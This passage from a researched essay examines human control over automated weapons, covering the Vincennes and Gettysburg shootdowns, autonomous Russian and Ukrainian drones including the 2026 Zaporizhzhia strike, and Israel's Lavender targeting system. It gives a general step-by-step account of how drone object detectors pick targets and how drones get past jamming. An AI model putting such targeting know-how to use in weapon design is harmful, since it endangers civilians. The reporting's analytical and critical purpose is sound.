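The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and share radar tracks better between systems. It noted that the IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war and was "puzzled" that nobody had repaired it. The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

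### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that investigators blamed the operators rather than Aegis. That is broadly right, although the computer contributed to the confusion.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *The Fog of War* how the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. An operator picked up a military IFF signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the Airbus, which was sending only the correct civilian signal. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable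 but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late and Dubai was in a different time zone.

The ship also called the aircraft repeatedly on distress frequencies, but never on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using, and got no reply.

Captain William Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the number Aegis had first given the airliner's track. The computer had since merged that track with one from another ship, kept the other ship's number, and reassigned 4474 to a U.S. Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The reply was that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

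Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry in comments included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that the sensor data were accurate and that no one had ever claimed Aegis could identify aircraft types. By his estimate, Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crowe found the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake, but he doubted that it had caused Rogers to fire, given everything else he feared.

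Crowe's judgement was generous to the captain, and Crowe was not a detached reviewer. After the shootdown, he had announced that the airliner was diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. There is also evidence that a careful observer could have done better. Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* heard the same F-14 report. He illuminated the aircraft with his missile radar, which would probably have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft didn't respond. He also saw it climbing steadily and concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, knew more than he did, so he didn't pass on his conclusion.

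On the *Vincennes*, Rogers ordered the launch himself, and his crew trusted a mistaken story over their own radar. The officer who deferred too much to the technology was on the other ship. These facts fit poorly with Singer's account, in which the *Vincennes* crew held only a veto and would not use it against the computer.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

By 2024 American warships had much better sensors and could share their tracks automatically. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking them with missiles and drones. On 22 December the *Gettysburg* shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and nearly hit another.

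Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The carrier's aircraft had attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected. As the jets returned, people on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Within about a minute the ship fired a missile at each. One jet's crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other jet's crew used afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Nobody died, and the ship did not fire at a third jet it had targeted.

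The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system also failed repeatedly without the people on watch knowing. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

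Many of the other causes were organisational. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, took no part in planning the strike and was changing its watch as the jets came back. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a decision that looked wrong.

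The investigators still held the captain responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025) and found that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025.

People across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, so time was not the main difficulty. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, too late to help either jet.

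### Where the decision lay

The case for letting a machine fire under supervision is strong when many missiles arrive together. In the illustrative example, an operator has 9 seconds for each of three tracks, but would have only about 2 for each of a dozen. Hawley accepts this despite his criticism of Patriot, and warns that operators can also fail by trusting the automation too little and restraining it when it should be left to act. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons makes an exception for supervised defences of this kind. If the targets really are missiles, a missed one can sink a ship, which is worse than the interceptor usually wasted on a false alarm.

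None of the four shootdowns was a case of that kind. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, Rogers had several, and the Navy judged that the *Gettysburg* had enough time. The published accounts give no interval for the F/A-18 in 2003, but a few more seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to question the track or check the mode. These crews had too little reliable information that could contradict what they already believed, or they failed to use it. If a supervisor sees only the machine's label, extra time provides no new information.

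Critics of supervision argue that the decisions that matter come earlier, when someone writes the classification rules and chooses the mode. The Patriot cases support this view. Under the broad criteria, the system classified a descending Tornado as a missile before anyone looked at it, and the person who wrote those criteria was not thinking of a Tornado in Kuwait. Because the batteries were kept in automatic mode, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. American law had long required "positive human control" over some missile defences, but Hawley says the requirement was never clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

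The argument is weaker at sea. On both cruisers, the captain made the critical decision shortly before firing, when the target was between a few kilometres and a few dozen kilometres away. Aegis only supplied tracks and data, some of them misleading. Moving from on-the-loop to in-the-loop control would not have saved the Airbus, because Rogers was already in the loop.

However, a default influenced both captains, which was that someone had to prove an aircraft was harmless. Crowe noted that without the F-14 report the Airbus would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. On the *Gettysburg*, a friendly jet that the system failed to recognise became "unknown" during a missile attack. The systems that could have shown these aircraft were harmless were broken, misread or unused.

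### What training, identification equipment and default settings can repair

Better IFF is the simplest fix. The British board concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, and one would probably have protected the jets near the *Gettysburg* too. After that incident, the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But IFF can only identify friendly aircraft that reply. It could not have helped with the phantom missile of April 2003, because there was no aircraft there to query. The Airbus replied with a correct civilian code, but the crew discounted it because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent the same kind.

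Displays can make correct data harder to misread. Crowe suggested that Aegis show whether a contact was ascending or descending, so that the crew would not have to work it out from successive altitude readings while the ship was turning hard and firing its guns. A display that showed "automatic: will fire when ready" might have stopped the tactical director in Iraq.

Patriot crews had been trained in routines, not in questioning the system. They now rehearse incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to challenge its classifications. Hawley still found that the courses were too short and that crews moved on to other jobs too soon. He reported that similar errors recurred in tests when events departed from the script. He also doubts that any training can make people good at supervising a machine that is almost always right. An Army general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes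 of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory studies of automation bias examine the same weakness.

Default settings can prevent a mistake without relying on anyone's alertness, but they have drawbacks. Narrower criteria would have excluded the Tornado, but might also have excluded an unfamiliar missile. Semi-automatic mode prevents an unintended launch, but may let a missile through if several arrive at once. Commanders could use automatic mode only for fast ballistic tracks and require approval for everything else, which would give people time to check the tracks most likely to be aircraft. This would not have saved White, because the false track in his case was ballistic.

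The Air Force's decision to withhold permission to fire after the second shootdown was the most restrictive default. Patriot did not fire again during the war, at friendly aircraft or anything else. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and that the restriction did no harm only because Iraq launched no more of them.

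## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 and drones that choose targets

The crew of a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser works close to its launchers and rarely loses contact with them. A small attack drone may be ten kilometres from its pilot, and often only a radio signal connects the two. In Ukraine both armies jam these signals constantly, which is the main reason drones there have become more autonomous.

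The pilot of a typical attack drone wears goggles and steers by video from a camera in the drone's nose. The video and steering commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Armies put jammers near whatever they most want to protect, so the link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target. Hills or buildings can also block it as the drone descends. Other jammers block satellite navigation signals such as GPS.

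IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones with software that recognises features such as crossroads and uses them to update the drone's position. A drone that has lost its satellite signal can then fly home, or carry on until it picks up the signal again, but a person still has to tell it what to attack.

If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, a human-in-the-loop drone cannot attack. Human-on-the-loop control fails too, because the supervisor sees nothing and an order to stop never arrives. Designers have three ways round this:

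- A cable. The drone unspools a thin optical fibre behind it, which carries video and commands and which no jammer can affect. The pilot keeps full control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.
- Terminal guidance. A person chooses the target while the link still works, and software flies the rest of the way.
- Onboard target selection. People choose an area and a kind of target, and software finds something that fits.

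### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies towards a truck, places a box around it on the screen and confirms the target. The software stores an image of what is in the box, finds it again in each new camera frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 100 km/h, the drone will still reach the truck about 18 seconds later. A person chose that truck, so the drone is a human-in-the-loop weapon, but nobody can call off the attack in those 18 seconds if a school bus pulls up alongside.

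*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the best-known estimate of the benefit. It says that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

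These round figures come from a study that drew on interviews, not from a controlled trial. Manufacturers have an interest in high numbers, and pilots may save the better drones for easier days. The figures measure how often a drone reached a target that a person had already chosen, so they don't cover onboard target selection.

### How software finds a target in a camera frame

A drone that selects its own targets needs an object detector, a neural network that finds and labels things in images. It works roughly like this:

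1. People collect pictures, draw a box around each object of interest and label it. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says that developers typically use thousands of images, with categories such as "military truck", "person" or fuel storage tanks.
2. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes and labels mostly agree with the human ones. Engineers then load the network onto a small computer in the drone.
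3. In flight, the network receives a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. One frame might produce "truck, 0.91" and "car, 0.64".
4. The software discards every box below a threshold that the engineers have set, perhaps 0.8. A lower threshold catches more trucks under camouflage nets, but also more farmers' lorries.
5. It follows the remaining boxes from frame to frame, and may require several detections in a row before it accepts one.
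6. If several objects qualify, a rule picks one of them, such as the nearest or the one with the highest score.
7. The position of the box in the frame tells the autopilot which way to turn. From here on, the drone flies as it would under terminal guidance.

Training material from the war is plentiful. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library.

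A high score means only that an object looks like the labelled pictures, and the object may not be a lawful target. An army lorry and a builder's lorry of the same model may produce the same score, and a propane tank looks the same whether soldiers or civilians buy the gas. People decide how to treat such cases, if at all, when they choose the categories, the threshold and the area, without seeing the object that the weapon will attack. The same was true of the people who set the Patriot criteria that a descending Tornado fitted.

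### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a building next to the station and exploded. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reports that Bubynets tried to run as the drone came towards her and died after reaching hospital.

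The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap model that Russia uses in large numbers. *The New York Times* published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. It relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who reconstructed the attack as follows:

1. Before launch, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station.
2. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Stored pictures of the terrain, which the software could compare with the view from the camera, helped it to stay on course.
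3. Near the station, the software looked for an object of a kind it had learned to recognise, probably propane tanks, and chose its aim point.
4. The drone dived, but it failed to get round the building in its way.

Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the strike, Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was then advising Ukraine's defence minister. He wrote that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers.

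### How strong the evidence is

The investigators had three main reasons for thinking that software chose the aim point.

They found no antenna for remote control on the drones. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering at the end, and the whole group's radio silence is further evidence against it. But as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone that follows a programmed route to fixed coordinates doesn't need such an antenna either. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades.

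The drones also contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was genuine and said it does not sell the module in Russia, though resellers do. A Jetson is powerful enough to run an object detector in flight, but engineers also use it for simpler jobs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes an analyst who describes the same module in another Russian drone as a device for terminal targeting, comparable to a self-guiding warhead.

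The best evidence is the code in the drone's module, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists say they found pictures of the terrain and software trained to recognise and attack certain kinds of object, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute concluded that the system had learned to track specific objects in a virtual environment. If this is right, the drone was equipped to do more than fly a programmed route, which would not require software that detects propane tanks.

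Everyone who examined the code works for or with one side of the war, and no independent analysis has been published. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, but it does not mention the wreckage of the fatal drone. Readers therefore have to rely on the officials' claim that the fatal drone carried the same equipment.

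Reports of other captured Molniyas also differ. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the computer in one as a FlyCore FC-202 board. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a separate detonation circuit that destroys the drone if someone opens its top cover. It would be odd for one team to booby-trap the cover but leave the code inside unencrypted, so perhaps Russia was trying several versions at once. If so, findings about one drone may not apply to the next.

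Even a complete copy of the code would show only what the drone could do. A flight log or stored video from the fatal drone could show whether the detector had found a tank before the dive, or whether the drone had descended at the programmed coordinates and missed. The wall it hit is consistent with both. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), omits that condition. On the published evidence, the drone could probably choose its own aim point, but it is somewhat less certain that it did so on 6 July.

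### Who selected the target

If the Ukrainian reconstruction is correct, Russian operators selected the petrol station and the software selected a tank within it. Both sides of an argument about whether a human selected the target could then claim to be right, because "select" can refer to either choice.

For the people who died, the choice of the station mattered more than the software's choice of where to hit it, which made a difference of some metres. The operators sent an explosive drone to a place where civilians buy fuel. Somebody had also chosen to train the detector to recognise propane tanks. These two human choices determined nearly everything about the attack. The critical decision was probably the route, which someone on the Russian side of the front programmed before launch, perhaps from a map or a satellite picture. After launch, nobody on the Russian side could see the street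 or stop the attack.

A pilot with a working video link would have had a last chance to notice the building, or a young woman running. It is unclear whether the pilot would then have called off the strike. Russian pilots with working video have killed many civilians, and a crew that had accepted the petrol station as a target might have carried on. But without the link, the crew could not have had the kind of second thoughts that made the Kiowa crews at Uruzgan stop firing.

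### The Harpy, the Kargu-2 and the "Terminator" test

Weapons that find their own targets are older than the war in Ukraine. The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition in Sari's example, dates from around 1990. It can find its targets with fairly simple electronics because air-defence radars emit signals it can detect. Civilian objects that emit similar signals are much rarer than ones that look like a truck. But the Harpy cannot determine who is standing next to the radar, or whether the radar is on a hospital roof.

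In its final report of March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with a camera, against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapons with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, which needed no data link to an operator. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously or killed anybody, though many newspapers took the report to mean that a robot had hunted people down by itself for the first time. The head of STM, the manufacturer, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. As at Zaporizhzhia, the dispute is partly about whether a weapon that could choose a target did so.

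A Ukrainian claim goes further than either. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs a drone company, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 about a test two years earlier. According to Inshe TV's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), a military unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar programmed ten drones to fly three to five kilometres towards the Russian lines, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link and sent no video. Kokhanovskyi said the users simply knew that everything in that area would be destroyed.

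Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and saw a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. The unit inferred that the ten drones had hit them. This evidence is weak because artillery or another drone could have done the same at an active front. Kokhanovskyi was not there, and he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly writes "if confirmed" before calling the strike the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat.

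If the test happened as he describes it, the software selected targets in a much stronger sense than at Zaporizhzhia. People chose only an area and a time, not any object within the area, and for at least some of the targets they never learned what the software had detected.

| Weapon | What people chose | What software chose | Could anyone stop the attack at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | A particular truck, seconds before impact | The steering | Only while the link lasts |
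| Harpy | An area and a list of radar signatures | Which matching radar to hit | No further human confirmation |
| Kargu-2 in Libya (disputed) | Unknown | Possibly the target | According to STM, an operator has to approve |
| "Terminator" test (unconfirmed) | A stretch of the front | Whatever it detected there | No |
| Molniya, 6 July (as reconstructed) | A particular petrol station | Probably a propane tank in it | No |

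### The V2U and the Russian programme

Before the autonomous Molniya, Russia had the V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence describes as a loitering munition with AI. IBTimes Australia reports that it contains a Jetson Orin, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese components. It navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the ground, so jamming satellite signals has little effect on it. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U also selects targets, while the analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media says that it uses machine vision in the terminal phase. The same hardware can support target selection or terminal guidance, so a software update could turn one kind of weapon into the other without any visible change.

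Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov believes Russia used the V2U to train its neural network and then moved the trained network to the cheaper Molniya. He said in an interview quoted in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. He thinks that Russia is ahead of Ukraine in this field, and that the larger, long-range Shahed drones will eventually choose targets in the same way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also describes a gradual move towards autonomous decisions, particularly in small units at the front.

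It is harder to tell how common these drones are. By this autumn, Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of them a day near Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds every month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Even 50 autonomous ones a day would be 1,500 a month, a twentieth of that total. Beskrestnov is the source of both the detection and shoot-down figures, and of most public statements about autonomous Molniyas. He knows the subject well and examines wreckage himself, but articles that repeat his posts don't independently confirm them.

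Defenders have had to change their methods because radio detectors can't pick up a drone that never transmits, and such a drone has no control link to jam. In early July, crews around Zaporizhzhia shot down an AI-equipped Molniya for the first time, using small interceptor drones.

### What Ukraine's rules allow

Ukraine's government and defence ministry officially forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. The article's source said commanders had told them that units use only semi-autonomous systems in real combat. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a drone battalion, explained that drones can lock on to a target and follow it over the last metres, while a person gives the order to strike.

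Taken literally, a ban on AI in the final stage would also forbid terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly, so the rule presumably covers the decision to attack but not steering. None of these accounts quotes the rule's text, and the ministry did not answer *New Scientist*'s questions about the legal status of fully autonomous weapons.

Some of Ukraine's own programmes come close to the limit or cross it. According to Haqqin.az's *Роботы выходят на войну*, the software of its Bumblebee drones handles take-off, navigation, target recognition and pursuit up to the final strike. Bumblebees have flown thousands of combat sorties. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky replaced as defence minister in July, told *The New York Times* that Ukraine had been using occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets by themselves. They attacked fuel depots and military equipment, and he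 said no civilians had died. Either the ban has an exception for tests or it had already been loosened. Kokhanovskyi says in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* that the government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rules.

His new project, ALITA, is an air-defence system with 64 interceptor drones that launch automatically when an attack approaches. Two people are to run the whole system, and a person must give the final command for each interception. If all 64 drones had targets within the same minute, each operator would have less than two seconds per approval. Approvals at that speed would satisfy a rule that requires human approval but leave no time to check anything.

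### Two military trucks among 200 civilian vehicles

As with Patriot in 2003, a low error rate can still produce many false alarms when harmless objects far outnumber real targets. In a hypothetical example, a drone's camera films a road carrying 2 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles. The detector recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones.

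On average, the detector finds 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 military trucks and reports 200 × 0.02 = 4 civilian vehicles as military, so about one in three of its 5.9 alarms is correct. If a single-use drone attacks the first vehicle that raises an alarm, it will probably hit a civilian vehicle.

In general, with *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct alarms is *md* / (*md* + *cf*). The same detector therefore performs very differently in different places:

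| Where the drone searches | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply track at the front | 20 | 5 | 19 | 0.1 | over 99% |
| Country road | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 4 | 32% |
| City approach | 2 | 2,000 | 1.9 | 40 | 5% |

The commander who draws the search area therefore influences the number of civilian deaths at least as much as the engineer who trains the detector. Better software also helps. On the country road, cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would make about nine in ten alarms correct.

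With a working link, a person who checked carefully could reject the four false alarms among the six or so raised. Without a link, any alarm could lead to an attack. Sending more drones does not cancel out the errors, because ten drones running the same network will tend to mistake the same delivery van for a target.

The example understates the risk of false alarms by treating each vehicle as if the camera saw it only once, when it actually captures many frames. If each frame carried an independent 2 percent risk of error, 30 frames would give a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98³⁰). Errors in successive frames are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, and requiring several detections in a row would lower it further. But a manufacturer who quotes an error rate should say whether it is per frame or per vehicle.

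The calculation does not describe what went wrong on 6 July. If the reconstruction is right, the detector was searching for a propane tank at a place that had propane tanks, so even a perfect detector would have chosen the same target.

### Whether software can outperform a tired pilot

Developers argue that trained software can identify and hit targets more precisely than a remote pilot can under battlefield conditions. The pilot may have been awake for 20 hours and be watching a grainy picture that breaks up near the target, whereas software gets the full camera image and does not get tired or frightened. Supporters also argue that an autonomous drone, unlike an artillery shell, can assess the scene until just before impact.

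Both arguments have some merit. Tired people do misidentify vehicles, and a drone that hits one truck is better than a barrage that levels a street. But the comparison with a shell favors the drone only if its software checks for reasons to abort. A network that can label a person could abort a dive when it detects a child. The published accounts of the Molniya's code don't indicate that anyone had programmed it to do so.

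Hit rates like Bondar's measure steering, so they cannot settle the question. A fair test, run by someone other than the manufacturer, would give pilots and software the same scenes, with realistic numbers of civilian vehicles, decoys, smoke and camouflage. Some pilots would be rested and others at the end of a long shift. The testers would count each side's missed targets, attacks on the wrong object and cancelled attacks, and would report target choice separately from steering.

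To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, testers in such a trial would need to show the detector about 3,000 different civilian vehicles and get no false alarms.

Combat supplies poor data because a drone without a link sends back no pictures and usually destroys its own records when it explodes. The unit in the "Terminator" test had to send other drones to find out what the first ten had done, and still could not tell what they had aimed at. An army can count the wrecks it finds, but it may never learn of civilian cars that its software misidentified as trucks.

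The results would also go out of date quickly, because people adapt to the detector. In Zaporizhzhia they now hang nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks, so the tanks no longer look like the ones in the training pictures. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, expects the Russians to study the detector's failures and correct them.

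## Lavender in Gaza: human approval of machine-made target lists

The drones around Zaporizhzhia have to recognise a target in flight, but decision-support systems can search for targets days or weeks before an attack. These systems find, rank or recommend targets but don't fire weapons, and people decide whether to strike. The American Maven system is one example, and Israel's military has used at least two others in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

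One of them, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings. It became widely known through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call. Analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that in the fighting of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that Gospel also reduced civilian casualties.

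Lavender scores people, so its results are harder to check than a list of buildings, which don't move. Staff have to establish both that a person is a fighter and where he is on a given night.

### From phone records to an air strike

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, another investigation for +972 and Local Call, drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The full text, which Green Social Thought reprinted, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

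1. Collect. The military gathers data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance.
2. Learn. Engineers give the software the records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software works out which features they share. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, gives examples for a machine of this kind, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
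3. Score. Almost everyone in Gaza receives a number from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.
4. Set a threshold. Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a potential target.
5. Approve. An officer checks the name.
6. Locate. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alert an officer when the person seems to have entered his home.
7. Estimate civilian deaths. Software takes the number of people who lived in the house before the war and reduces it by the share of the neighbourhood that has supposedly left. If half have left, a house of ten counts as a house of five.
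8. Strike. The air force bombs the house, usually at night, and for junior suspects usually with unguided bombs.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on Lavender, Rehak, a computer scientist, identifies the scoring method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown, and it measures how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. A high score therefore means that someone's records look like a militant's. According to Abraham's sources, this sometimes happened with police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had bought his old phone.

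### The numbers the officers gave

At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale, without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

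One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice, and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The two military wings have no women, so a female voice meant the software had made a mistake. This check could catch a phone a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

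Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect and more than 100 for some senior commanders. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission to risk 15, and that the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. But the army reportedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender only after about two weeks, and another officer said that everyone it marked went into the tracking programs some weeks later. So it is unclear how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked, or how long the 20-second checks were normal.

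### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of this. Their *Response as Sent to the Guardian* states that the IDF uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that the database is a list of people the army may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definition, and commanders must then judge the proportionality of each strike individually, not by category.

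The IDF added that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that its pilots could also drop unguided bombs accurately. It said that Hamas deliberately places fighters and weapons among civilians, which Abraham's sources also said to some degree. It denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In June 2024, the military publicly described similar rules for Gospel, which required analysts to investigate the system's suggestions themselves and get an authorised officer's approval.

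The disagreement is partly about words, since a database can store a score, and scoring a person is different from ordering a strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF's statement about prediction is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, of which Abraham obtained footage. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. However, he was talking about the fighting in 2021 and may have meant an earlier system.

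The most important disagreement is over the independent examination. The IDF says its directives require it, but the officers say the army had waived it for junior suspects.

### What later reporting added

Later reporting has supported the officers' accounts most strongly on civilian deaths. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts how journalists examined dozens of military records, interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers attack low-ranking fighters even at the risk of killing 20 civilians.

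The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. By this account, 20 was the point at which someone more senior had to decide. In practice, the threshold differs from a blanket permission for strikes below it only if officers sometimes refused such strikes, and the published accounts contain no information on how often they did.

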